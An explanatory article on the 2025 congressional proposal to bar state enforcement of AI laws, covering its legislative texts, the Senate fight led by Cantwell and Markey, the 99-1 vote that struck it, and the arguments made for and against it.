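# Cantwell, Markey and Senate Democrats against the 2025 moratorium on state AI laws

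## The proposed moratorium and the vote that removed it

In May 2025 the US House of Representatives passed a budget bill with a clause that would have stopped states for ten years from enforcing most of their laws on artificial intelligence. Senate Republicans rewrote the clause several times in June, first to fit the Senate's budget rules and then to win over a holdout in their own party. Maria Cantwell of Washington and Ed Markey of Massachusetts led the Senate Democrats against it, calling it a giveaway to large technology companies. Its sponsors renamed it a "temporary pause" before the vote, but they and nearly everyone else kept calling it the moratorium. On July 1 the Senate deleted it by 99 votes to 1.

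The states acted first because Congress had passed no general statute on AI. Reason's *Senate Votes 99–1 To Remove AI Moratorium from 'Big, Beautiful Bill'* reported nearly 100 state AI laws and nearly 1,000 more pending proposals. They covered subjects ranging from deepfakes to discrimination in automated hiring, according to Tech Policy Press. In Axios' *AI moratorium rebranded "temporary pause"* (2025), Jeff Jackson, North Carolina's Democratic attorney general and a former congressman, said that members of Congress filed a number of narrow, bipartisan AI bills after ChatGPT appeared, but the House majority leadership then sent word that it would block all of them.

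Federal law can override state law, a power lawyers call preemption. Congress normally does this by writing its own rules to replace the states'. The moratorium would have blocked state AI laws without setting federal rules, an approach that DLA Piper's briefing *Ten-year moratorium on AI regulation proposed in US Congress* (2025) called uncommon.

Republicans put the moratorium in a budget reconciliation bill. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate to end a filibuster, and Republicans held 53 seats, but a reconciliation bill on spending, revenue and debt can pass by simple majority. Under the Byrd Rule, any senator can object to a provision in such a bill that lacks a real budgetary purpose. The presiding officer then rules on the advice of the parliamentarian, the Senate's procedural adviser, and it takes 60 votes to set the objection aside. The ban on enforcing state law therefore had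 to be written as a budget item, which explains much of its odd form.

### The House text

Section 43201 of the House bill gave the Commerce Department $500 million to replace old computer systems with commercial AI. The moratorium was subsection (c), reproduced in AGORA's *One Big Beautiful Bill Act 2025, Section 43201* (2025). It would have barred states and localities, for 10 years after enactment, from enforcing their own laws "limiting, restricting, or otherwise regulating" AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems that had "entered into interstate commerce." Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, defended including the ban in a budget bill by calling it a "necessary term and condition" of spending the money.

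The bill defined its terms broadly. Its definition of "artificial intelligence" came from a 2020 statute and covered, roughly, any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions toward goals people have set. An AI model was a software component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to turn inputs into outputs. An AI system was any data system, hardware or tool that runs even partly on AI. The broadest term, automated decision system, covered any computational process derived from "machine learning, statistical modeling, data analytics, or artificial intelligence" whose simplified output, such as a score, would "materially influence or replace human decision making." That could include a fairly ordinary formula for ranking loan applicants.

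States could still enforce some laws under the moratorium. It exempted laws whose main purpose and effect was to remove obstacles to AI or speed up permits for it. It also exempted laws that put no substantive requirement on AI, such as rules on design, performance, data handling, documentation, liability or tax. Such requirements were allowed only if they came from federal law or from a generally applicable law, meaning one that covers conduct whatever technology is used. The law also had to treat AI and comparable non-AI systems the same way. A fraud statute would pass that test, but a law ordering audits of hiring algorithms would not. Fees had to be based on cost and equal for AI and comparable non-AI systems.

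The House joined these conditions with "and," so a law, read literally, had to meet all of them. Very few fraud statutes could, because promoting AI is rarely their primary purpose.

Under one exception, states could enforce any provision to the extent that breaking it carried a criminal penalty. A committee spokesperson told IAPP, the privacy professionals' association, that the House added this exception late, after consulting consumer protection groups, partly out of concern for laws against child sexual abuse material.

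Two Democrats tried to remove the moratorium before it reached the House floor. Frank Pallone's amendment failed in the Energy and Commerce Committee on May 14, and Luz Rivas's failed in the Rules Committee. The full House therefore voted on the moratorium only as part of the whole bill, which it passed on May 22 by 215 to 214.

### The Senate versions

On June 5, Ted Cruz of Texas, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, released a text that turned the House's outright ban into a condition on federal money. A committee aide attributed the change to the Byrd Rule, according to Roll Call's *Revamped Senate AI provision faces quick opposition*. The money came from the Broadband Equity, Access, and Deployment (BEAD) program, a $42.45 billion fund that Congress created in 2021 to extend internet access through the states.

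TCAI's *New version of 10-year state AI law ban tied to broadband funding* (2025) reproduces Cruz's version in full. It added $500 million to BEAD and let states also spend program money on AI infrastructure. It kept the ten-year term but added a new penalty. The government could not obligate (commit) BEAD money to a state that was enforcing AI laws of the barred kind, and it could deobligate grants (withdraw the commitment) if a state fell out of compliance. The condition applied to all amounts "made available to carry out this section," and that section governs BEAD as a whole.

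Changes to the exceptions drew less notice. The revised text dropped the criminal-penalty exception and replaced the equal-treatment test for generally applicable laws with the phrase "a generally applicable law, such as a body of common law."

By June 23 the parliamentarian had cleared a revised text, which Axios had seen. It called the moratorium a "temporary pause" but kept the ten-year length. It also set aside $25 million for master services agreements, which are bulk purchasing contracts, for AI infrastructure. People familiar with the talks told Axios that this helped the provision survive the Byrd Rule because it gave part of the section a small budgetary effect. When new bill language came out on June 25, Cantwell objected that it still put the whole $42 billion at risk. Cruz maintained that his revisions had removed the risk to the older funding.

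On June 27, Senate leaders released their replacement for the entire House bill. Majority Leader John Thune formally proposed it the next day as amendment No. 2360 (Congressional Record, June 28, 2025). The moratorium was now section 40012 of this text, which would become the Senate's bill unless senators amended it. The moratorium would still last ten years, and the two sides still disagreed about how much broadband money depended on it.

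Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, was the holdout. Her state had passed the ELVIS Act, which restricts the use of AI to copy an artist's voice without consent, and she did not want it suspended. On June 29, she and Cruz settled on a compromise, amendment No. 2602, which would have replaced section 40012 with a new version. The Congressional Record (2025) for the session that began on June 30 prints it in full. The amendment would have shortened the pause to five years and applied it only to states that accepted part of the new $500 million, though Cantwell and Markey denied that this made the rest of a state's BEAD grant safe.

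The compromise also named kinds of generally applicable law that states could continue to enforce, including laws on deceptive practices, child online safety, child sexual abuse material and a person's name, image, voice or likeness. It replaced one of the earlier "ands" with "or," so a law no longer had to promote AI to be exempt. But the same sentence required such laws to address AI "without undue or disproportionate burden," and opponents focused their criticism on that phrase.

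### June 30 and July 1

The Senate began voting on amendments on the morning of Monday, June 30, in a vote-a-rama, a series of short debates and roll calls that ends only when senators stop offering amendments. Cantwell and Markey filed an amendment that day to strike the moratorium entirely. The Senate Commerce Committee's announcement, *Cantwell, Markey File Amendment to Strip AI Moratorium from GOP Reconciliation Bill*, directed almost all its criticism at the compromise, which then looked likely to be the version that would matter. It quoted Steve Bannon and more than twenty organizations against the deal.

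The deal had collapsed by the evening, with Blackburn withdrawing and joining Cantwell on a new amendment, No. 2814. Like the one Cantwell and Markey had filed, it would strike the moratorium. Markey and the Maine Republican Susan Collins cosponsored it, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Sends Reconciliation Package Back to House With 800 MHz Pipeline*.

The compromise was still on the schedule after the agreement behind it had collapsed. When Thune read out the order of business at about 4 a.m. on July 1, the compromise, No. 2602, came first and the amendment to strike came second. Cruz called up the compromise, spoke for it, and then withdrew it. "In this body, your word is your currency," he told the chamber. He said the deal would have passed easily, but the other side had backed out a couple of hours earlier. President Trump had called it a "terrific agreement." Cruz blamed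 outside interests and named China, California's governor Gavin Newsom, a teachers' union leader and "radical left-wing groups." Brown and O'Brien (2025) pointed out in *Senate pulls AI regulatory ban from GOP bill after complaints from states* that he left out the many Republican governors, attorneys general and state legislators who had also opposed the measure.

Cruz then proposed that the Senate adopt Blackburn's amendment by voice vote, which leaves no record of how each senator voted. He said he recognized that many colleagues would prefer not to vote on the matter.

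Blackburn answered that there had been "problems with the language" and regretted that the two of them had not found wording to protect governors, state legislators and attorneys general. Congress, she argued, had shown that it could not legislate on emerging technology, while the states were already protecting children and performers. She asked for a recorded vote. The log kept by the Senate Press Gallery (2025) has the voting open at 4:09 a.m. and the result at 4:24. It was roll call 363: 99 in favor, Cruz among them, and one against, Thom Tillis of North Carolina. (The Record files all this under June 30, because the Senate had not adjourned since Monday morning.)

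The Senate passed the rest of the bill at noon, 51 to 50, with Vice President JD Vance breaking the tie. The House accepted the Senate's version on July 3 and Trump signed it on July 4, according to the law-firm blog Inside Privacy. The amendment had removed the whole section, including the $500 million for BEAD as well as the pause.

### Which version the Senate struck

Reports differ on the length of the moratorium that the Senate removed. Axios (2025), The Washington Times (2025) and Cantwell's announcement, the Senate Commerce Committee's *Senate Strikes AI Moratorium from Budget Reconciliation Bill in Overwhelming 99-1 Vote*, described it as ten years. Communications Daily described the language "in its final form" as a five-year freeze.

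The amendments show that the moratorium the Senate removed was ten years long. The operative text of No. 2814 is "Strike section 40012." That section was in the substitute bill Thune had proposed on June 28, a day before Blackburn and Cruz submitted their compromise. The five-year term appeared only in the compromise, which never became part of the bill. Bill Sponsor's *Senate Amendment 2602 to Senate Amendment 2360* (2025), a legislative tracker's entry, lists that amendment as withdrawn. While the deal was still pending, the AFL-CIO, the labor federation, contrasted the deal's five years with the ten "proposed in the underlying bill." Communications Daily seems to have mistaken the compromise, the last version negotiated, for the text of the bill.

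### Would the deal have "passed easily"?

Cruz's claim is hard to test because the compromise never got a vote, but it had some basis. Andrews reported in *US Senate abandons proposed state AI law moratorium as compromise falls through* that the deal had momentum before Blackburn left it. Jim Steyer of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that fought the moratorium, said afterward that the moratorium had looked as though it might survive until only hours before the vote.

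The claim that the compromise would have passed easily is more doubtful. If all 47 members of the Democratic caucus had voted no, Cruz could have lost three of the 53 Republicans and still won on Vance's tie-breaking vote. Josh Hawley of Missouri had opposed the June 5 text and planned an amendment to remove it, and Collins cosponsored the amendment that passed. If both had also opposed the compromise, it would have had 51 votes with Blackburn and 50 without her. It could therefore still have passed with Vance's vote after she withdrew her support, but only if Cruz lost no other Republican. Some Democrats might have voted for a five-year moratorium because the bill otherwise contained a ten-year one, but their allies were telling them that the compromise was worse.

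The 99 votes to strike the moratorium do not show how many senators opposed it. By the time of the roll call, the five-year compromise had been withdrawn and its author had asked the Senate to delete the section. A senator who had been ready to vote for the compromise on Monday afternoon could either vote yes with everyone else or go on record for a ten-year version that Cruz himself had given up and many Republican governors opposed. Cruz voted to strike minutes after praising the agreement to the chamber, and nobody would count him as an opponent of it. Even the lone no vote is difficult to read as support for the moratorium, since Tillis opposed the whole budget bill and voted against it at noon.

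## Why Cantwell, Markey and other Democrats opposed it

Most of the Senate Democrats who spoke against the moratorium accepted that Congress could override state AI laws, and Cantwell and Markey both wanted a national AI law. They objected to Congress overriding the states' rules before it had written any of its own. Martin Heinrich of New Mexico, who had served on a Senate working group on AI in 2024, told reporters on May 13 that a ten-year ban was not appropriate when Congress "hasn't exactly been forward-leaning" about guardrails. He thought the argument for preemption would be better if Congress had already passed a bipartisan AI law, according to Privacy Daily's *Multistate AI Group Seeks GOP Buy-In Against 10-Year Moratorium* (2025).

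### What they objected to

Markey made the same argument more angrily on the Senate floor on June 3. Republicans had no plan to regulate AI, he said, and wanted to stop anyone else from doing it. He compared AI to social media. Congress had left those companies alone for a decade, and the country now had a privacy crisis and a mental health crisis among teenagers, which the states had begun to deal with. (The Congressional Record's copy of the speech, *AI Civil Rights Act* (2025), names the speaker as Merkley, an Oregon senator. Markey's office published an excerpt as his own in *Markey Blasts Republican Efforts to Ban State AI Regulation* (2025).)

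Recent experience supported the claim that Congress would leave a gap. At a June 18 press conference, Cantwell recalled that she, Blackburn and their committee colleagues had worked on federal AI bills in the previous Congress but could not get them passed (Senate Commerce Committee, *Virtual Press Conference on an AI Law Moratorium*, 2025). By her count, 24 states enacted AI laws in 2024. On June 29, she told the Senate that she was always ready to legislate, but that it "isn't going to happen anytime soon" (Senate Commerce Committee, *Cantwell Shines a Light on the Ugly in Republicans' Big Beautiful Bill*).

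Democrats called the moratorium a "giveaway" because it would have freed AI companies from state audits, disclosures and liability rules without requiring anything of them in return. Companies exempted from fifty sets of state rules would ordinarily have to follow a federal set instead. Jonathan Skrmetti, Tennessee's Republican attorney general, made the same criticism, saying that Americans would spend ten years "at the mercy of the judgment of big tech."

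Democrats also used the word to attack Republicans' motives. Markey said in the Senate Commerce Committee's June 30 announcement that Republicans were acting "to line the pockets of Big Tech billionaires." That accusation fits the facts less well than the complaint about unequal terms, because Cantwell's own list of opponents, in the Senate Commerce Committee's *New Cruz Budget Reconciliation Bill Same as the Old* (2025), included Anthropic, a leading AI developer. The complaint about unequal terms holds whether or not every company wanted them.

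Opponents also objected to the moratorium's length. Mark Warner of Virginia called the House proposal "short-sighted," and Markey argued that states must be able to respond when they see harm, which a decade-long ban would prevent. In a June 3 letter that IAPP quoted, state legislators wrote that the moratorium would "freeze policy innovation" just when governments needed to experiment. A shorter term would not have satisfied Cantwell or Markey. Cantwell said on June 18 that she would accept neither a ban nor a temporary pause, and both senators fought the five-year compromise as hard as the original.

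Their last objection was to using budget reconciliation to pass the moratorium. Cantwell said that reconciliation "isn't really meant to carry public policy," and Markey argued that the ban had no effect on the federal budget. John Hickenlooper of Colorado, then the only state with a comprehensive AI law, told reporters who asked about the House proposal in May that he had not known such a thing was legally possible and that it "takes lawlessness to a new level." A senator could object to the use of reconciliation and still favor preemption, which made the argument useful for courting Republicans.

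### Different emphases

Cantwell talked about the moratorium mostly as a consumer-protection problem. On June 18 she described a constituent who paid a fee to someone posing as the actor Kevin Costner, expecting Costner to visit the Seattle area. The example was weak because ordinary fraud law already covers it, and the House text was meant to leave such laws alone. Skrmetti addressed that difficulty better. He conceded that traditional laws clearly reached some AI schemes, including price-fixing with shared software, but he worried that companies would invoke the moratorium in every consumer case involving a product with an AI component.

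Her other examples depended less on old law. After the vote she listed robocalls, deepfakes and self-driving cars as things states could keep regulating. On the floor she had told Cruz that his own state's governor, Greg Abbott of Texas, had signed a law on licensing and deploying autonomous vehicles a week earlier. She also used the supporters' argument about China against them, saying the bill would keep states from acting against scammers who used products from Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba. She repeatedly raised broadband money, which she accused Cruz of holding hostage.

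Markey focused on children and discrimination. He told the Senate that the House language could prevent states from stopping social media platforms that target teenage girls with ads for dangerous weight-loss drugs. He also cited biased hiring tools and algorithms that wrongly deny medical care to older people. He said Republicans were choosing "Big Tech over kids, families, seniors, and disadvantaged communities." Markey also made the broadband argument, but he had started with civil rights and had a civil rights bill.

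### The AI Civil Rights Act

Markey introduced the Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act in 2024 and in June 2025 presented it as what Congress should be doing instead of the moratorium. It covers algorithms that play a part in a "consequential action," meaning one likely to significantly affect a person's access to things such as work, housing, health care, credit, insurance or government benefits, or how that person fares in the criminal justice system. An algorithm would count even if it doesn't make the decision, as when a program only ranks applicants for a human manager.

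*The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act*, Markey's section-by-section summary of the bill, explains that companies would be barred from selling or using such an algorithm if it discriminated by race, sex, disability, age or another protected trait. The ban includes disparate impact, where a practice harms one group more than others even if nobody intended it.

Most of the bill is about detecting harm early enough to prevent it. Before an algorithm's release, its developer and the company deploying it would each have to check whether it might cause harm and, if so, hire an independent auditor for a full evaluation. The deploying company would repeat the check every year, hiring an auditor again if it found harm, and the developer would review the results. Both would have to take reasonable steps to prevent the harms they found, consult affected communities, and certify that harm was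 unlikely and that the benefits outweighed it.

People would get notice before dealing with a covered algorithm. The Federal Trade Commission, the main federal consumer-protection agency, would have two years to write rules letting people choose a human decision-maker instead, and rules for appealing an algorithm's decision to a person. The commission, state attorneys general and individuals could bring cases.

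The bill would have replaced only part of what the states stood to lose, because it deals with consequential decisions and would do little about a faked campaign video or a chatbot that passes for a person. It also had no prospect of passing soon. Markey said in the same June 3 speech that he saw no appetite among Republicans even for a serious discussion. He was still promoting the bill in December 2025, when Government Executive (2025) quoted him on its three pillars, "equity, accountability and choice."

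### Four kinds of state law at risk

*Summary of AI Moratorium Provisions and Impacts on State Laws* (Cantwell, 2025) lists the laws that Cantwell's office thought the moratorium would suspend. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a nonprofit that also opposed the measure, separately rated more than a dozen laws as likely, possibly or unlikely to fall under the House text. Lima-Strong (2025) reported the ratings in *The State AI Laws Likeliest To Be Blocked by a Moratorium*.

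Colorado's AI law was the clearest case. It would have required those who build or use high-risk AI systems to take reasonable care to protect consumers from algorithmic discrimination, which was some of what Markey wanted nationally. Because the law explicitly regulated AI systems and made their developers liable, none of the House text's exceptions covered it, and the nonprofit rated it "likely" to be blocked.

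Utah required certain businesses to tell consumers when they were dealing with generative AI, which produces text or images, and required other businesses to say so if a consumer asked. The requirement is light, but it applies only to AI. A company that uses human phone agents has nothing comparable to disclose, so the law would have failed the House's equal-treatment test. The nonprofit also put the law in the "likely" group.

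Washington State let a political candidate sue over an ad that used AI to alter the candidate's appearance, speech or conduct without a disclosure. Cantwell told reporters that the state acted after someone faked President Biden's voice in calls to New Hampshire voters, but those calls went out in January 2024, and her office's own summary dates the law to 2023. She had a reasonable case that the moratorium would block the law, because it worked through civil suits and the House's exception covered criminal penalties. Still, it was less certain to be blocked than Colorado's law, since it regulates what a campaign publishes more than the software the campaign uses. The nonprofit rated other laws against deepfakes as only "possibly" covered.

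By Cantwell's count, seventeen states gave consumers the right to opt out of profiling, the automated processing of personal data to predict things such as someone's health, finances or behavior. Many of these provisions did not single out AI, but they were at risk because the House definition of an automated decision system included statistical modeling. Steve Elkins, the Democratic legislator who wrote Minnesota's privacy law, told IAPP that its profiling rules would probably fall even though they do not contain the words "artificial intelligence". Collin Walke, a former Democratic legislator in Oklahoma, doubted that the moratorium would apply to state privacy laws. According to Cantwell's summary, the privacy laws would survive, but their provisions on AI systems would not.

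Opponents also disagreed about New Hampshire's limits on how state agencies use AI. Cantwell's office listed them among the laws the moratorium would block, but Americans for Responsible Innovation thought they were unlikely to be affected because the House text covered only AI that had "entered into interstate commerce." Both seem partly right, since the text would probably cover commercial products an agency buys but not systems it builds itself.

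Some of the protections had not yet taken effect. Two California laws on AI transparency were due to start in January 2026, and Colorado's law in February. The moratorium would have prevented these protections from starting, a real loss but somewhat different from the erasure of hundreds of laws that Cantwell described.

### What a minority could do

Democrats could not filibuster a reconciliation bill, but if the parliamentarian found that the moratorium broke the Byrd Rule, its supporters would need seven Democratic votes to keep it. On June 3, Markey threatened to raise a Byrd Rule objection if the Senate kept the House language. That language, an outright ban, would probably have violated the rule, according to Inside Global Tech's *Senate Parliamentarian Clears Revised State AI Enforcement Moratorium for Reconciliation Bill* (2025). Cruz's June 5 rewrite avoided the violation.

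Cantwell met the parliamentarian on June 18, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Bipartisan Senators Oppose 10-Year Ban on State AI Regulation* (2025). That weekend the parliamentarian cleared the rewritten provision anyway, which Bloomberg Tax's *Senate Keeps Ban on State AI Rules in Trump Tax Bill* (2025) called a surprise. Democrats kept asking how much broadband money the condition covered, and the parliamentarian reopened her review. On June 27 Democrats announced that she had found the provision compliant only if its conditions applied to the new $500 million, as Axios' *Senate parliamentarian approves revised state AI pause* (2025) reported. The challenge limited what Cruz could do but did not remove the moratorium.

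Meanwhile the Democrats tried to slow the bill down. On June 11 twelve Democrats on the Commerce Committee wrote to Cruz asking for a markup, where the committee would debate and amend the bill. Blackburn sat on the committee, so a markup could have exposed the Republican split weeks before the floor vote, but the text went to the floor without one. The letter, which appears in the Office of Senator Lisa Blunt Rochester's *Blunt Rochester, Cantwell, Commerce Committee Democrats Call for Regular Order* (2025), mentions the moratorium in only one sentence, among complaints about radio spectrum, air traffic control and the Coast Guard. That sentence accuses Cruz of trampling "states' rights," a phrase that Republicans use more often.

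Democrats could still offer amendments, which need only a simple majority. Markey announced on June 10 that he would file one against the moratorium. Hawley's office had already said he planned to draft one with Democrats, according to Axios (2025). Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader, promised to force one vote after another on the whole bill to put Republicans on the record, CFO Dive reported. Two other Democrats targeted the broadband provisions. Ben Ray Luján of New Mexico wanted to send the bill back to committee with instructions that BEAD money be used to connect every home, business, library and school before any of it paid for AI infrastructure. Lisa Blunt Rochester of Delaware proposed deleting any language that would undermine affordable internet access, according to Communications Daily's *Senate Democrats Eye BEAD Reconciliation Amendments as Vote-a-Rama Begins* (2025).

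Cantwell and Markey filed amendment No. 2763 on June 30. In a letter by Venzke (2025), the American Civil Liberties Union told senators that it would count the vote in its ratings of them. But even with every Democrat in favor, the amendment needed four Republican votes to pass.

### The Republicans they needed

Cantwell had been publicly seeking Republican allies since at least June 18, when she held a press conference with Blackburn, Skrmetti and Nick Brown, Washington's Democratic attorney general. In May, Skrmetti had helped lead a letter to Congress from 40 attorneys general, representing 37 states, the District of Columbia and two territories, according to *TN Attorney General Co-Leads Bipartisan Letter to Congress Opposing Budget Amendment* (Tennessee Attorney General's Office, 2025). The signers included Republicans from Ohio, Arkansas, Utah and Virginia. The attorneys general would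 have had to stop enforcing the laws, so they could speak about the consequences with more authority than a senator from the minority party.

The June 27 letter from 17 Republican governors (2025) probably mattered more to Republican senators. The governors praised the budget bill and Trump's goal of American dominance in AI, then asked Congress to remove this "one small portion." They objected, as Democrats had, that Congress would suspend state protections in favor of "as-yet-unwritten" federal rules and was burying the change without proper debate. They did not mention Big Tech or broadband. A Republican senator could therefore oppose the moratorium without turning against the president or sounding like Markey. Of the 53 Senate Republicans, 32 came from states whose governors had signed, including Thune of South Dakota.

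Advocacy groups also joined the coalition against the moratorium. Cantwell's list of opponents included the Teamsters, Public Citizen, the Heritage Foundation and the National Association of Evangelicals. On the right, Bannon and the activist Mike Davis told their audience to call senators and reject what Davis called "AI amnesty."

Markey and Blackburn both claimed credit after the Senate struck the moratorium. Markey's office titled its statement *After Weeks of Markey Raising the Alarm, Senate Strikes AI Moratorium* (2025), and Blackburn's office titled its own *Blackburn Leads Effort to Remove AI Moratorium from Big Beautiful Bill* (2025). The Associated Press gave most of the credit to conservatives in *How a GOP Rift Over Tech Regulation Doomed a Ban* (2025).

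Blackburn was decisive on the last day, but she needed persuading. Her own governor, Bill Lee, had signed the June 27 letter, yet she still made a deal with Cruz two days later. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* attributed her change of mind to what happened next: the Institute for Law & AI published an analysis suggesting that the compromise would not protect the laws she cared about, advocacy groups took it to Senate leaders, and Bannon and Davis reportedly called her office. IAPP's *Competing Republican visions for tech policy in the 118th Congress* gave more weight to a letter from 130 organizations about the same flaw, and reported that she abandoned the deal when Cruz would not remove the wording. In both accounts, outside groups did more than Senate Democrats to change her mind.

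Even then the opponents may have been a vote short. *AI Moratorium Stripped from BBB* quotes a reporter who counted three likely Republican no votes that night, though Davis insisted there were more. The governors' opposition made a fourth plausible. A fourth would have been enough only because the Democrats stayed united. Cruz needed a Democrat's support to offset another Republican defection, and he did not find it.

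## Why Cruz and much of the technology industry supported it

Cruz and his allies saw the same gap in federal law as the Democrats, but they worried more about the state laws that might fill it. Cruz made most of the argument at a Senate hearing with four technology executives on May 8, 2025, which Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2025) reproduces. He ended by asking the executives whether they would support a ten-year "learning period" without comprehensive state AI laws, or some other form of preemption.

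Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, replied that he wasn't sure what a learning period meant, but that one light-touch federal approach sounded great. Lisa Su of the chipmaker AMD also asked for a federal approach, and Michael Intrator of CoreWeave, which runs data centers, agreed with both. Only Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, supported giving the country time. The executives mostly wanted one set of national rules, which the moratorium did not include.

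### The case they made

Supporters argued that AI is interstate commerce, which the Constitution lets Congress regulate. Grover Norquist, the president of Americans for Tax Reform, said that AI "spans state lines," so regulation had to come from Washington. A company that sells the same chatbot in every state may find it cheapest to follow the strictest large state's rules in all of them. Smith said this had happened with privacy. The United States never passed a national privacy law, but Europe did, and most sizable American companies now apply the European rules at home because it is more efficient.

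Cruz feared that California would do the same for AI. He pointed to SB 1047, a state bill that he said would have created a "California DMV for AI model registration." He also said the bill had been overwhelmingly defeated, but the legislature passed it and Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Smith drew a different lesson from privacy. He said that a country with no rules of its own cannot influence anyone else's, so "You must do something." His example is a better argument for a federal law than for a moratorium.

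The interstate argument won over some people who would normally side with the states. Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, said she favored states' rights almost all the time, "and on this one, I'm not." She was leaning toward Cruz, provided he was right that laws like Tennessee's would survive, according to Privacy Daily's *Cruz Says AI Moratorium Won't Impact Tennessee Copyright Law* (2025). Colorado's Democratic governor, Jared Polis, also supported the moratorium, despite his state's AI law.

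A central argument for the moratorium was that differing state laws would burden small companies. Altman told Lummis that it was hard to imagine how OpenAI, which could afford more lawyers than most companies, would comply with 50 different sets of regulation. The American Innovators Network, which represents start-ups, said that complying with a patchwork of laws "on a paper-thin budget" kept new firms out of the market. The US Chamber of Commerce said small businesses would be hit hardest. Both groups' statements appear in the Senate Commerce Committee's *ICYMI*, a collection of endorsements that Cruz's staff published in June.

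Other supporters presented the moratorium as a way to gain time. The Consumer Technology Association said it would give Congress "the space" to write a national framework, and Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, called it a compromise that put getting regulation right ahead of passing it quickly. Thune wanted a "light touch" and hoped that Congress would legislate "at some point." But when a reporter asked how Congress could know which policies would work in ten years, he answered, "I don't think you can," according to Axios' *Thune urges "light touch" on AI regulations*. Mike Rounds of South Dakota, a Republican who had helped lead the Senate's AI workshops, also wanted a consistent national policy but conceded that getting anything through Congress quickly had become extremely difficult. That difficulty makes the ten-year term easier to understand,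 but it also makes it harder to describe the moratorium as just a way to gain time.

Finally, supporters pointed to competition with China. Cruz said in September that AI would reflect the values of whichever country won the race, and that China would use it for surveillance and control if it won (the Senate Commerce Committee's *We Must Do Both*). Doug Kelly of the American Edge Project, a group aligned with the tech industry, told The Texas Tribune that a "fractured, state-by-state system will only slow us down."

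The witnesses in May agreed that the American lead was narrow, but they gave little evidence that state AI laws threatened it. When senators asked what would keep the country ahead, they talked mostly about electricity, chips, skilled immigrants and sales abroad. Smith said that the slowest permit for Microsoft's data centers was a federal one, for wetlands, which took 18 to 24 months, while state and local permits took six to nine months. Altman did say that a European-style system of government approval before release would be "disastrous," and that OpenAI already launched products later in Europe because of the rules there. Brian Schatz, a Hawaii Democrat, answered that he didn't think anyone on the committee was proposing such a system.

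### The Internet Tax Freedom Act

Supporters often compared the moratorium to the Internet Tax Freedom Act of 1998. Cruz called that act a "10-year internet tax moratorium" that had stopped state laws from balkanizing online commerce. The Congressional Research Service's *The Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2016) explains that the original moratorium ran for three years, from October 1998 to October 2001. Congress then extended it eight times and made it permanent in 2016, so the precedent offered little reassurance to anyone who doubted that a "temporary pause" on state AI laws would end.

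The act barred states from taxing internet access, for instance by adding sales tax to a household's monthly bill, and from imposing "multiple or discriminatory" taxes on electronic commerce. Two states could not both tax the same sale unless one gave credit for the other's tax, and a state could not tax a book bought online at a higher rate than the same book in a shop. The rest of state tax law stayed in place, according to the statute's text in the Multistate Tax Commission's *Internet Tax Freedom Act* (2023). The act did not suspend state laws on fraud, privacy or consumer protection.

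The comparison has some merit, because the ban on discriminatory taxes resembles the House moratorium's rule that states treat AI and comparable non-AI systems alike. Frazier and Thierer (2025) also cited the act in *Understanding the Proposed AI Moratorium*, a guide for the free-market think tank R Street Institute, to answer the complaint that Congress was removing protections without replacing them. They wrote that Congress overrode state policies in the 1990s without substituting a new federal regime, and relied on existing law to deal with any harm.

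The tax ban is a fair reply to anyone who called the moratorium unprecedented, but a ban on taxing something affects a state differently from a ban on regulating it. By one estimate, the tax ban cost states as much as $6.5 billion a year in potential revenue. A state that could not enforce its rules on hiring algorithms would lose a means of protecting job applicants, and could not replace it by taxing something else.

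The 1998 act also let thirteen states that had taxed internet access before October 1998 keep doing so, whereas the AI moratorium covered existing state laws. Congress set up a 19-member commission, with eight seats for state and local governments, to study the subject and report within 18 months. Unlike the moratorium, the act also imposed conditions on companies. An internet provider benefited from the tax ban only if it offered customers software to screen out material harmful to minors.

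Cruz went further and credited the hands-off policy of the 1990s with America's technology boom. He cited five straight years of record productivity and investment growth by 2000, but most of those years had passed before the tax act took effect. The Congressional Research Service thought the tax ban probably helped some poorer people get online, but noted that only about 6% gave cost as their reason for staying offline. Cruz also cited the Telecommunications Act of 1996, which overrode state barriers to new phone and internet companies and may have mattered more than the tax act.

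Frazier and Thierer also listed older precedents. In banking and medicines, federal standards replaced state ones, so those examples support the kind of law the Democrats said they wanted. The deregulation of airlines in 1978 and trucking in 1994, when Congress stopped states from regulating things like rates and routes, is a closer match to the moratorium. But those laws were about prices and competition, while much of the state AI legislation was about harm to the public.

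### How large was the patchwork?

Supporters most often cited the figure of 1,000 bills. Frazier and Thierer reported that legislators had introduced more than 1,000 AI-related bills in the first five months of 2025, the vast majority of them in the states. Far fewer had become law, nearly 100 according to *Reason*. Public Citizen, which opposed the moratorium, counted at least 200 laws that it would have blocked, according to Bloomberg Government's *State Policymakers On Guard Against Future Federal AI Preemption* (2025). That count covered "automation-related" laws, including rules for self-driving cars.

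Supporters sometimes described bills as laws. When Thierer praised the Blackburn-Cruz compromise, he referred to a "growing patchwork of over 1,000 AI-related laws," most of which were only bills.

Even 100 laws would not mean 100 sets of rules for any one company. A start-up that sells hiring software is not affected by one state's rules on faked campaign ads or another's limits on how its own agencies use AI. It needs to know how many states regulate hiring software and how much their rules differ, which the totals for all AI laws don't show.

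There was even less evidence on cost. Frazier and Thierer cited two pending bills, New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act and a safety-protocol bill in Illinois, which would have required developers to file reports and undergo regular outside audits. They admitted that this "may not seem too onerous," but argued that such costs add up quickly for smaller labs. They gave no estimate of the costs, and neither did the business groups in the Senate Commerce Committee's collection. The American Innovators Network said that compliance had already become "a complete barrier to entry for startups." This is hard to believe because Colorado's law, the broadest of the state laws, had not yet taken effect.

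In a June 23 letter to Thune and Schumer, the attorneys general of California, Connecticut, Delaware, New Jersey, Oregon and Vermont called the worry about a patchwork overstated. They argued that states regularly work together and build on one another's laws, according to a summary by the law firm Fox Rothschild. The attorneys general had an obvious interest in keeping their powers. Copying also helps only so much, because two statutes with the same structure can still have different definitions and deadlines, and a company still has to check both.

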